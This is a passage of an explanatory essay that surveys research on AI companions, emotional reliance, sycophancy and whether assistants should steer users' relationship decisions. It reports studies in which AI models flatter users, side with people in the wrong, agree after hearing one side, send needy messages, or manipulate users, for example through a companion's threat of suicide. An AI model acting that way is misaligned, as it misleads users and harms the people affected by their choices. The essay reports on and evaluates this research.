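Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without an assistant, so the small overall fall in loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial is hard to interpret, as its researchers acknowledge. The holidays or the season could have caused it.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is much larger than any difference consistent with Kirk and colleagues'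 figures.

The groups did differ in how much they wanted to connect with others. On day 7, the Replika users averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar on day 14 but had gone by day 21. This could mean that the chatbot made people keener on company, which many would welcome, or that it left them needier. The questions covered only whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment, and some people may have been thinking of Replika when they answered.

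People who saw Replika as more human-like were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day, where 1 would be a perfect match). Their social health scores showed no such connection. Participants also attributed some degree of mind to Wordle and the other word games, and in the first week those who attributed more mind to the games reported more social benefit from them. So part of the correlation may come from some people answering questions more generously than others.

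Other researchers have found clearer benefits. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that companion apps make users less lonely (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024). Maples and colleagues (2024) linked chatbot use to relief from suicidal thoughts among students. Fang and colleagues accept that even short-term use can reduce loneliness.

These results need not conflict with the month-long trials, because a conversation can make someone feel less alone for an evening without changing how lonely she is four weeks later. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern for mood. The brief relief is still worth having, and for a person in despair it may be worth more than anything a questionnaire could detect a month later. None of the three trials specifically recruited isolated people, so we can learn little from their averages about someone like a bedridden woman who has outlived her friends.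 The trials also didn't test an assistant trained to give therapy.

### Warmth and accuracy

A warm default might also make an assistant less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*.

Kirk and colleagues checked for similar effects in their steered model, using 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other abilities. At the doses used in the trial, most scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's, and a warmer model solved mathematics problems about as well as before. But sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose steadily with the dose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. This range of doses was slightly wider than the trial's.

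As with the GPT-4o update, people can object to the flattery without having an opinion about machines as friends. But users may not notice it. In the trial, participants rated the warm and cold versions equally helpful, though the warm ones were presumably more sycophantic.

The sycophancy also makes the attachment results harder to interpret, because the steering vector increased warmth, invented experiences and agreeableness together. The trial can't show which of them made people sad to leave. Joanne Jang at OpenAI wanted an assistant that was warm without an invented past. The trial doesn't show whether people would become less attached to such an assistant, or whether a designer can add warmth without flattery.

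### When an effect counts as a harm

A trial can show that a default makes people more attached, but whether that is bad for them is a separate question. Kirk and colleagues argue that it may be. They recognise that excitement also fades while attachment deepens in a good marriage, but they worry because people felt less understood by the assistant as the weeks passed, and their well-being didn't improve.

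This argument relies on two judgements about relationships. The first is that attachment should bring growing mutual understanding. Many people would agree, but others are deeply attached to a taciturn father or a dog and don't expect to feel better understood each month. The second is that a relationship should improve a person's measured well-being. Someone who visits a dying parent every day may have a lower well-being score because of the visits and still have no doubt that she should go.

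The comparison with human relationships is also untested. Nobody in the trial spent ten minutes each weekday writing to a human stranger, and doing so might not have raised their scores either.

A less contentious version of the argument rests on the user's own standards. Whatever anyone thinks of machines as company, a person who keeps returning to something she enjoys less and less may have reason to complain. But that depends on whether she minds, since she could be sad that the conversations are over without wishing she weren't sad.

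Some judgements about relationships enter earlier, through the questionnaires. The quoted statements in the table are ones that participants in the trials rated.

| Measure | Example | Assumption, if the score is read as good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| Socialising (Fang and colleagues) | Number of friends the person has seen or heard from in the past week, with nine or more scoring highest | More human contact is better |
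| Loneliness (Fang and colleagues) | "I am an outgoing person", which lowers the score | Reserved people are lonelier |
| Loneliness (Guingrich and Graziano) | "I am no longer close to anyone" | Nobody is content without close ties |
| Problematic use (Fang and colleagues) | "I turn to the chatbot to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety" | Seeking comfort from a machine is a symptom |
| Emotional dependence (Fang and colleagues) | "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available" | It is unhealthy to need a machine that much |

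A contented hermit would score badly on the first three. The scales still have some use, because most people who are no longer close to anyone are unhappy about it. The number of friends somebody has heard from is also a fact, and a researcher makes a value judgement only by counting it towards "social health".

Other items leave the judgement to the respondent. The item "I am unhappy being so withdrawn" raises the loneliness score only for people who mind being withdrawn. Likewise, users who have tried and failed to cut down on using the chatbot have a problem by their own standard. A trial that used only such items would come closer to neutrality, though it would miss people who have lost touch with their friends and no longer care.

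Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial answered questions about loneliness, including whether they could find companionship when they wanted it. If a man decides after a month that ChatGPT counts as companionship, he will score as less lonely even though he sees nobody new. Whether that is an improvement or only a change in how he uses the word depends on what companionship is, and people disagree about that.

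In the same trial, Fang and colleagues applied a standard of this kind to ChatGPT's replies, using a language model to label each message. Their list of "prosocial" behaviour includes reminding users of the value of human connections and advising them to limit their use of AI. The opposite list includes lack of empathy and implying that the assistant can replace human relationships. ChatGPT reminded people of the value of human connections in about 23% of its messages to the control group, who typed. A company that trained its assistant to score well on the prosocial list would make it encourage people to turn to their friends by default.

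## How do researchers decide when reliance is too much?

A company that wants its assistant to discourage excessive reliance needs to know how much is excessive. Researchers can judge this fairly well for tasks with right answers. They show a person several of an assistant's answers, some of them wrong, and record which ones the person accepts. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers the person accepts, and underreliance is the share of right answers the person rejects.

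Suppose an assistant gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong, and a trusting user accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Then

underreliance = (80 − 76) / 80 = 5%

overreliance = 14 / 20 = 70%

A suspicious user accepts only 60 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, which gives 25% underreliance and 20% overreliance. Which user relies on the assistant better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer is w times as bad as rejecting a right one, the trusting user's mistakes total 4 + 14w and the suspicious user's total 20 + 4w. The suspicious user does better when w is above 1.6, as it presumably is for questions about drug doses but may not be for pub quiz questions.

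So these measures also need a value judgement, but it concerns the cost of errors, and people who disagree about it can still agree on which answers were wrong. (The effort of checking matters too. Someone who accepts a wrong answer because checking it would take an hour counts as overreliant on that answer, but if the mistake is trivial she may well have been sensible.)

### Comfort has no answer key

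Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that emotional support has no equivalent of a wrong answer. Suppose a woman tells an assistant about her day on 90 evenings out of 100. To measure her overreliance, somebody would have to decide on which of those evenings she should have rung a friend or gone to bed instead. Measuring her underreliance would mean deciding on which of the other ten evenings talking to the assistant would have done her good.

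Researchers therefore use other standards. Some look at how much people use the assistant, whether it replaces time with other people, or whether it interferes with sleep, work and other obligations. Others use warning signs from clinical practice, or ask whether users are acting on their own values.

These standards lead to different conclusions about the same people. A bedridden woman who has outlived her friends might talk to an assistant for three hours a day, be glad of it, and be distraught to lose it. A man might talk to one for an hour every night, no longer ring his brother and often be late for work, but prefer his life this way. A student might use one for ten minutes a day and have just let it talk her into a well-paid job she considers pointless.

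| Standard | Bedridden woman | Man who no longer rings his brother | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | Too much | Depends on the limit | Fine |
| Displacement of other people | Fine | Too much | Fine |
| Interference with daily life | Fine | Too much | Fine |
| Clinical analogy | Possibly too much | Possibly too much | Fine |
| The user's own values | Fine | Fine | Too much |

A limit on hours is the easiest standard to apply, but choosing the number is a value judgement that is easy to miss. Usage data can't show where to set the limit. Even the heaviest user in the trial by MIT and OpenAI averaged less than half an hour a day, so a one-hour limit would have counted no one in it as too reliant.

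### Displacement and daily life

Researchers who use a displacement standard judge reliance by what people give up for it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) use one in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, an analysis of Reddit posts, probably by teenagers, about companion chatbots. One poster described using a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. The researchers call this dependence because of what the poster gave up, and say that frequency of use alone doesn't define dependence.

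Hardly anyone would dispute that a teenager's sleep matters more than a chatbot, but contact with people is harder to judge. One poster wrote that the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, so real people now found it harder to meet their expectations. That could be a loss, or the poster may have stopped putting up with unkind friends. Namvarpour and colleagues give part of their standard when they describe problematic use as displacing "valued activities", but they don't say who decides which activities are valuable. Many posters complained about their own habits, and in those cases they made that judgement themselves.

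The study can't show how common such dependence is. The researchers drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, but they selected the posts with a keyword search that gave extra weight to combinations such as attachment with distress. A language model then judged which posts were likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. The collection also includes somebody who practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt. A measure of displacement would miss that benefit unless it also counted the human contact that an assistant leads to.

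### Borrowing from the clinic

Questionnaires about problematic use are often modelled on addiction and cover signs such as withdrawal, relapse and a need for increasing use. This works well for people who keep trying to stop and can't, but it is less convincing for distress at losing the assistant. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. These reactions count as withdrawal if the model is addiction but as bereavement if it is friendship, and nobody thinks that grief for a friend proves the friendship was excessive. Choosing the model therefore involves a value judgement, which is not visible in a questionnaire that covers only symptoms.

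Yankouskaya and colleagues' LLM-D12 scale measures instrumental dependency, which concerns tasks, separately from relational dependency, which concerns emotional ties. Researchers can therefore distinguish a programmer who can't work without an assistant from a widower who can't get through the evening without one. But the scale calls both "dependency", which already suggests that a lower score would be better.

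Attachment theory provides another clinical analogy. Psychologists call people securely attached if they are comfortable with both closeness and time apart, and anxiously attached if they constantly fear abandonment. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to the assistant instead of the user. An anxious companion sends needy messages and sulks when the user mentions other people, much as Ani did on Grok. The researchers recommend that companions default to secure attachment, with replies such as "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back."

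They recommend that a companion by default let people leave without complaint, and it is hard to think of a way of life that this conflicts with. They also recommend that it encourage time with friends and family and react positively when users mention other relationships. This second default assumes that the friends and family are good for the user. A woman with a violent husband, for example, would be badly served by a companion that reacted positively whenever she mentioned him.

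Knox and colleagues state their values more openly than most. They count someone as harmed by an AI companion if he is worse off overall than he would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. They list ways of being worse off, including poorer relationships with other people and less contact with the physical world, and they describe many of their causal claims as speculative. But they don't fully explain the standard for "responsibly designed". They also list the ability to offer healthier relationships than humans can as a potentially harmful trait. They worry that people would come to find human relationships inferior or burdensome, even though they concede that some measures of well-being might improve. Someone who cared only about well-being would have no reason to list that trait.

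### Drawing the line by kind of reliance

Nguyen and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to define emotional overreliance without a limit on its amount. They reject a threshold of intensity because they would have to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. Instead, they say that reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or reduces the user's autonomy. (Their introduction also lists reliance that becomes "increasingly intense", which sits awkwardly with this.)

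To make the definition usable, the researchers searched studies of companion apps for behaviour that an observer could recognise in a conversation, and found 14 types. They then looked for these behaviours in chat histories that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated for an earlier study. After removing transcripts that consisted only of storytelling, they had 114 transcripts from 110 people. The table lists all 14 types.

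| What the user does | Times coded | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Depends on it for comfort or closeness | 178 | 16 |
| Defers to it about feelings or major personal decisions | 87 | 13 |
| Is upset when it steps out of its role | 42 | 8 |
| Takes on emotions from it | 32 | 9 |
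| Fears losing it or seeing it change | 27 | 2 |
| Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 |
| Feels hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 |
| Says it understands or supports them as no human does | 16 | 5 |
| Says it makes them less lonely by filling a gap in human company | 7 | 4 |
| Says they need other people less | 5 | 5 |
| Keeps coming back despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

At least one of these appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The 63.2% is a poor measure of overreliance as the researchers define it, because sharing private matters and treating the AI as a companion make up 62% of everything they coded, and they say neither is harmful in itself. The three types that most clearly involve exclusivity or compulsion (claims that no human compares, reduced need for others, and failed attempts to stop) make up 1.3%. Deferring to the AI, the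 clearest case of reduced autonomy, adds another 5%.

Compulsion may be more common than a single case suggests, because it takes time to show. Only 63 of the 130 people in the wider collection had usable dates on their chats, and half of those histories covered about two hours or less, which is too short for anyone to relapse.

Several of the types also depend on a view of what human company is for. The woman who finds an assistant easier to talk to than her sister might well count as claiming exclusivity, though she may only have meant that her sister interrupts. Feeling less lonely is also on the list if the AI fills a gap in human company. De Freitas and colleagues treated reduced loneliness as a benefit of companion apps, so the same remark could count as a benefit in their research and a warning sign here.

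### Reliance and harm

Nguyen and colleagues keep reliance separate from harm so they can check whether the two occur together. They list 35 harms, which may affect the individual, a particular relationship or the user's wider social life. They count a harm only if the conversation links it to the AI, so they would include a user's sadness because the AI seemed cold, but not sadness about losing a job. They found harms in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. The most common were negative emotions, with 37 instances, and dependency, with 19.

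Separating reliance from harm improves on measures that treat attachment as harm by definition, but the separation is incomplete. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", although the researchers define them there as reliance with some additional problem. It is not very surprising, then, that dependency was the harm that most often occurred when users depended on the AI for comfort.

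Some of the other harms can be interpreted more charitably. One user told a companion chatbot that they hadn't realised how lonely they were until the conversations began. The researchers give this as an example of negative emotion, but noticing loneliness can be the start of doing something about it. In another case, a young woman became distressed when the chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she couldn't afford one. Encouraging her to seek therapy is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic want their assistants to do.

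The researchers don't claim that reliance caused any of these harms. With only 12 cases, and no comparison group, they couldn't have shown it.

### What agreement between judges can show

Five of the co-authors, from computer science and communication, applied the labels. Three to five of them coded each transcript independently, and they kept a label only if a majority supported it. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The median for the 14 types was 0.73, which is respectable for material this ambiguous. Agreement was lowest for failed attempts to stop, at 0.53.

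High agreement shows that trained people can recognise the same behaviour from the same description, not that the behaviour is excessive. If a company labelled prayer a sign of dependence, five colleagues could learn to agree on which messages mention prayer, but their agreement wouldn't show that the label was right.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could apply the labels. For 12 of the 14 types, at least one of their set-ups passed a threshold they had chosen for the study. No set-up recognised any example of users needing other people less, or of users failing to stop. These are two of the most worrying types of behaviour, but there were only six examples of them in total, too few for a fair test.

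The tests also made detection look easier than it would be in a real product, because they included only four other messages for every genuine example. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the messages in which users defer to the AI and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a test with that ratio, 80% of its flags would be correct. In the transcripts, users deferred to the AI in 87 of 12,726 messages, and at that rate only about 10% of its flags would be correct. Half of the other messages in the tests were deliberately difficult, so a real detector might raise fewer false alarms. The researchers acknowledge the problem and warn that a false alarm can disrupt a relationship the user finds supportive. They want more intrusive responses to require stronger evidence.

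They are also frank about the value judgement. They write that calling a pattern overreliance can "encode normative assumptions" about how people should seek support and divide intimacy between humans and machines. They see the taxonomy as a way to find patterns that deserve a closer look, and say that it doesn't define how much intimacy with an AI is appropriate. (One of them, Munmun De Choudhury, discloses that she sits on OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.)

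### OpenAI's measure

OpenAI has to decide what its model should say, so it must do more than find patterns. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a taxonomy that separates healthy engagement from concerning use. Its example of concerning use is someone who seems to be attached only to the model, and whose relationships with other people, well-being or duties suffer for it. The company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

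Heightened attachment is much broader than attachment at the expense of everything else, so the estimate doesn't show how many people meet the definition. OpenAI also cautions that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates may change significantly.

OpenAI reported three improvements in how its updated GPT-5 model handled emotional reliance. It estimated that, in ordinary use, replies falling short of its desired behaviour were about 80% less common than with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who judged 507 replies in difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired ones than with GPT-4o, an older model. On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the August version scored 50.7% and the new one 97.6%, so failures fell by about 95%. The three figures come from different conversations and judges, and the clinicians' figure uses a different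 model for comparison, so they can't confirm one another. The clinicians' figure is the smallest and probably the most informative, since it doesn't depend on an automated grader.

The judges were psychiatrists and psychologists from a network that OpenAI had assembled. Across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health topics, they agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time, a rate OpenAI calls fair. Two people judging by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Because the clinicians disagreed on roughly a quarter of the cases, the automated score of 97.6% can't reflect a consensus among them. It shows how closely the model follows OpenAI's own taxonomy.

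Clinicians are a sensible choice for judging replies to someone in crisis, but they have less authority over whether a person who isn't ill should prefer machines to people. In OpenAI's sample conversation, the user says only that he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. He mentions no neglected duties, lost friends or unhappiness, so he doesn't clearly meet OpenAI's definition of concerning use. Yet ChatGPT tells him that he deserves "connection with others too". OpenAI doesn't state the judgement behind this reply, which is that the preference itself calls for a gentle correction.

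### The user's own values

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, avoid asking how much reliance is good for people in general. They ask whether a conversation might lead a user away from the truth or from the user's own values. They call this disempowerment, and it comes in three kinds:

- Reality distortion, when the user's beliefs become less accurate. An assistant might confirm, from one side of the story, that a woman's partner is manipulating her.
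- Value judgement distortion, when the user's judgements drift from what she really cares about. The assistant might tell her to put protecting herself ahead of talking to him, although she values openness more.
- Action distortion, when what the user does no longer fits her values. The assistant might write him a confrontational message, which she sends unchanged.

This standard allows an unusual amount of reliance. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to somebody isn't disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill, such as steering by the stars after satellite navigation arrived. The bedridden woman could talk to her assistant all day without being disempowered, though ten minutes could be enough to disempower the student who took the pointless job.

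The researchers examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a tool that let them study patterns without reading individual chats. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation after they had filtered out purely technical ones, and they checked its ratings against human labels. Anthropic reports these rates of severe potential for disempowerment:

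| Kind | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | about 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, with each kind appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The rate was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 9.5% showed some potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% for science and technology. The researchers also rated four conditions that make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment in 1 in 1,200, severe dependency in 1 in 2,500, and treating Claude as an authority to a severe degree in 1 in 3,900.

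These figures measure potential rather than actual effects, because a transcript rarely shows what happened next. They also don't establish whether attachment is common. Researchers found severe attachment in 0.08% of conversations with Claude, heightened attachment in 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and some sign of reliance in 63% of donated companion chats. These findings are compatible because the researchers counted different things among different people. None of the three teams counted people who rely on an assistant too little, such as someone in distress who is too ashamed to use one. A company that acted only on these measures would have a reason to make its assistant more distant but no reason to make it warmer.

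### How users rated the conversations

Among the conversations they chose to rate, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment. It fits what happened with GPT-4o, where training on such ratings may have helped to produce flattery.

The pattern changed when users seemed to have acted on what Claude said. Approval fell below average if their judgement or actions appeared to have gone wrong. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then came back to say that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs, and appeared to act on them, still rated the conversations well. People can notice when a message doesn't sound like them, but they get no such signal when they have accepted a conspiracy theory. Users who rate conversations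 may also differ from those who don't, and Anthropic cautions that the ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad conversations.

Regret is good evidence under this standard because it comes from the user. The classifier usually has no record of regret, so it must infer what the user cares about from one conversation. It looks for signs such as a user handing over a moral decision, or Claude calling somebody "toxic" or "abusive". Such a label is sometimes accurate, though, and a woman who has been making excuses for an abusive partner may need to hear it said plainly.

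Sharma and colleagues are open about their own value judgement, which is that values are personal and each person must discover them for herself. They connect this view with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Many people would agree, but a devout man who asks what his religion requires doesn't think he is discovering his values for himself, and he may regard the wish to do so as vanity. The researchers could reply that deference is one of his values, so he isn't disempowered when he defers. That fits their definition, but a classifier given only his request for a ruling might still flag it.

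The standard also concerns only the person using the assistant. If the woman who sent her flatmate a harsh message later feels that it wasn't like her, the assistant has disempowered her. The assistant hasn't disempowered her if she understood the quarrel correctly and the message expresses her values, regardless of how it affected the flatmate.

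## Should an assistant influence how people treat each other?

The flatmate who received the harsh message took no part in the conversation that produced it. The assistant had only the other flatmate's account of the row, and its reply was likely to affect them both.

Conversations about relationships are fairly common. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and counted each user once, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these (6%), the user asked what they should do in their own life. Relationships accounted for 12% of these requests, or about 4,500, behind health (27%) and careers (26%).

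### Reasons, persuasion and manipulation

An assistant can influence a user by giving her reasons, which she can check and weigh for herself. Persuasion is a broader term for trying to get someone to believe or do something, by giving reasons or by other means. Manipulation, such as a companion's threat of suicide, bypasses her reasoning. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues treat persuasion through evidence and argument as compatible with respect for a user's autonomy, and manipulation as a threat to it.

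Appeals to emotion are harder to classify, because emotions can be a sensible response to the facts. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle starts from the ideals that beliefs should be true and emotions should fit the situation. He argues that manipulating someone means trying to move her away from those ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Frightening a driver about black ice is therefore manipulative if the speaker thinks the road is dry, but not if he thinks it is icy.

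Advice to see friends more often can be manipulative or not, depending on how the assistant gives it. Suppose the assistant tells the man with the bad week, "You said last month that you felt better after seeing Tom." If he did say it, this is a reason, and he can decide how much it matters tonight. "Your friends must be wondering why you've dropped them" is manipulative if the assistant has no idea whether they are wondering and says it to make him feel guilty. "Why not call a friend?" gives no reason, but its purpose is obvious and he can say no.

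A subtler case is an assistant that mentions only considerations in favour of friends, all of them true. Each is a reason, but somebody has selected them to lead to one conclusion. This is persuasion, and a user who thought he was getting an even-handed view could fairly complain.

Noggle's test goes by the influencer's own ideals, so a designer who sincerely believes that people ought to feel guilty about neglecting their friends doesn't manipulate the man by making him feel guilty. Someone with a different idea of friendship would probably say that she does. Both could agree that inventing a worried friend is manipulative. But when the facts are true and the dispute is about which emotion fits, the line between manipulation and moral advice depends on a view of good relationships.

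### "Should I break up with him?"

In August 2025 OpenAI described how ChatGPT should handle important personal decisions. If a user asks whether she should break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer", as PC Gamer reported in *OpenAI now says ChatGPT 'shouldn't give you an answer' when asked*. It should instead ask her questions and help her weigh the pros and cons.

A Model Spec rule called "Don't have an agenda" points the same way. In it, OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Steering can include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and emphasising some viewpoints over others. (The words "of its own" leave room for an agenda that OpenAI has written into the Spec, such as supporting people's ties to one another.)

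The reply "Only you can decide" seems perfectly neutral, since it favours neither staying nor leaving. The assistant also has good neutral reasons for not giving a verdict. The user has a right to choose her own partner, which people with very different ideas of love can accept, and the assistant has never met the boyfriend and has heard only her account of him.

But an assistant that helps her think has to choose what to ask. "Are your needs being met?" suggests that the relationship should serve her, while "What have you promised each other?" suggests that she also has obligations to it. Both questions are open and polite, and a user could easily reach different decisions after ten minutes of one or the other. The assistant could ask both, but it would still have to decide where to start and when she had considered enough. Saying nothing further doesn't avoid the problem either, because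 under OpenAI's rule, refusing to engage with a controversial topic can also be a form of steering.

The assistant could start from what the user has already told it. Infobae describes an example from the October 2026 revision in which the model helps somebody compare job offers. It may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. In the boyfriend case, the assistant would say, "You've told me that you want children soon and he doesn't. Is that still the main thing?" This is more useful than a generic list of pros and cons, but it works less well just after a quarrel, when most of what she has mentioned will be complaints.

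In his review of the revision, thezvi objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The break-up question is difficult if the boyfriend is kind but dull. If he hits her, "Only you can decide" is true but badly inadequate, and most people would want the assistant to tell her that she is in danger and where to get help. So the default needs an exception, and somebody has to decide how badly a partner must behave before the exception applies.

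### Counselling without advice

Carl Rogers based a method of psychotherapy on this kind of restraint in the 1940s. A non-directive counsellor listens, puts into words what the client seems to feel, and avoids advising, diagnosing or judging. If a woman complains that her boyfriend never listens, the counsellor might say, "You feel alone with him." Rogers believed that people tend to develop in a good direction when somebody accepts them warmly, and that advice mostly hinders this.

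Even Rogers may have steered his clients more than he intended. In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax analysed recordings of one of Rogers's cases and found that Rogers responded more warmly to some kinds of remark than to others. Most of the kinds he favoured became more frequent as the therapy went on. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how a counsellor could influence a client without ever giving advice. An assistant that never recommends a break-up might still encourage one by sounding more interested whenever the user mentions leaving.

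A more basic objection is that non-directive counselling favours individual choice over duty, family and commitment. In *On Becoming a Person* (1961), Rogers wrote that clients who made progress moved away from "oughts", meeting other people's expectations and pleasing others, and towards directing their own lives. Many people would consider some of those changes a loss. The sociologist Robert Bellah and his colleagues complained in *Habits of the Heart* (1985) that Americans who had absorbed the language of therapy found it hard to explain their commitments except by what they personally gained.

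Suppose a woman asks whether she should leave her husband, who has dementia. An assistant that asks only what she needs, how she feels and what she wants from the next ten years will miss her promise to stay. Similarly, if a daughter's family expects a say in her engagement, telling her "Only you can decide" implies that her family is mistaken.

A defender of non-directive counselling can reply that who makes a decision is separate from what should count in it. The woman may decide for herself and still give her promise more weight than everything else. This seems right, and it mostly justifies saying "Only you can decide", except to somebody who believes that her church has already settled the question. But it doesn't justify asking only about the woman's feelings and needs.

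Rogers's clients had also chosen to see a counsellor, and they usually came back, so he could notice when things went badly. A user who asks about her boyfriend between two questions about a spreadsheet hasn't chosen therapy, and the assistant may never hear what happened.

### Taking the user's side

Many assistants have had the opposite problem and been too ready to judge in the user's favour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people. They measured the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly did or didn't endorse it.

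On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. The researchers appear to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Because of this selection, the human rate of 0% doesn't show how strict people generally are. The models, which included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, are no longer recent.

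Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four dilemmas adapted from the forum, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The table shows the differences between participants who got supportive replies and those who got critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

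| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with the reply presented as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants in the imagined dilemmas also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either judgement. Making an assistant sound more reserved, or reminding users that it is a machine, would therefore probably not remove this effect.

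People rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher for quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return with similar questions. In the tone and live experiments, they also had more trust in the supportive AI's competence (6–8% higher) and in its honesty and good intentions (6–9% higher). Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. As with GPT-4o, user ratings would favour a flattering default, which some users would consider neutral.

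The experiments compared support with criticism and had no group that received no advice. They therefore show that the choice between the two matters, but not whether support made people more stubborn or criticism made them more apologetic. The researchers also treat willingness to repair the relationship as the better outcome, which is reasonable for the forum posts, where a large group of strangers had found the poster at fault. In the live experiment, however, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

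### What Anthropic changed

In a study of guidance conversations, Anthropic had another Claude model check for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all the guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. Claude would agree that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The 25% isn't comparable with the 51% from the Reddit posts, because the forum had already judged those users to be at fault.

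Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships in which, for example, a user criticises Claude's first assessment or gives a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them. This is difficult for the new models because a model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have said already. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other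 areas of guidance.

In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That seems more helpful than either reassurance or criticism.

Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the models, so it can't tell how much the new training contributed. The measure also detects only too much agreement, so a model could score well by doubting everyone, including women who are right about their partners. Anthropic reports no matching figure for unwarranted doubt.

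OpenAI has also been reducing flattery. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an update on 29 October 2026 made GPT-6 less flattering for people who use ChatGPT without signing in or on the Free and Go plans. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same, so how much ChatGPT flatters a woman who asks about her flatmate may now depend on her plan.

### How strong the influence can be

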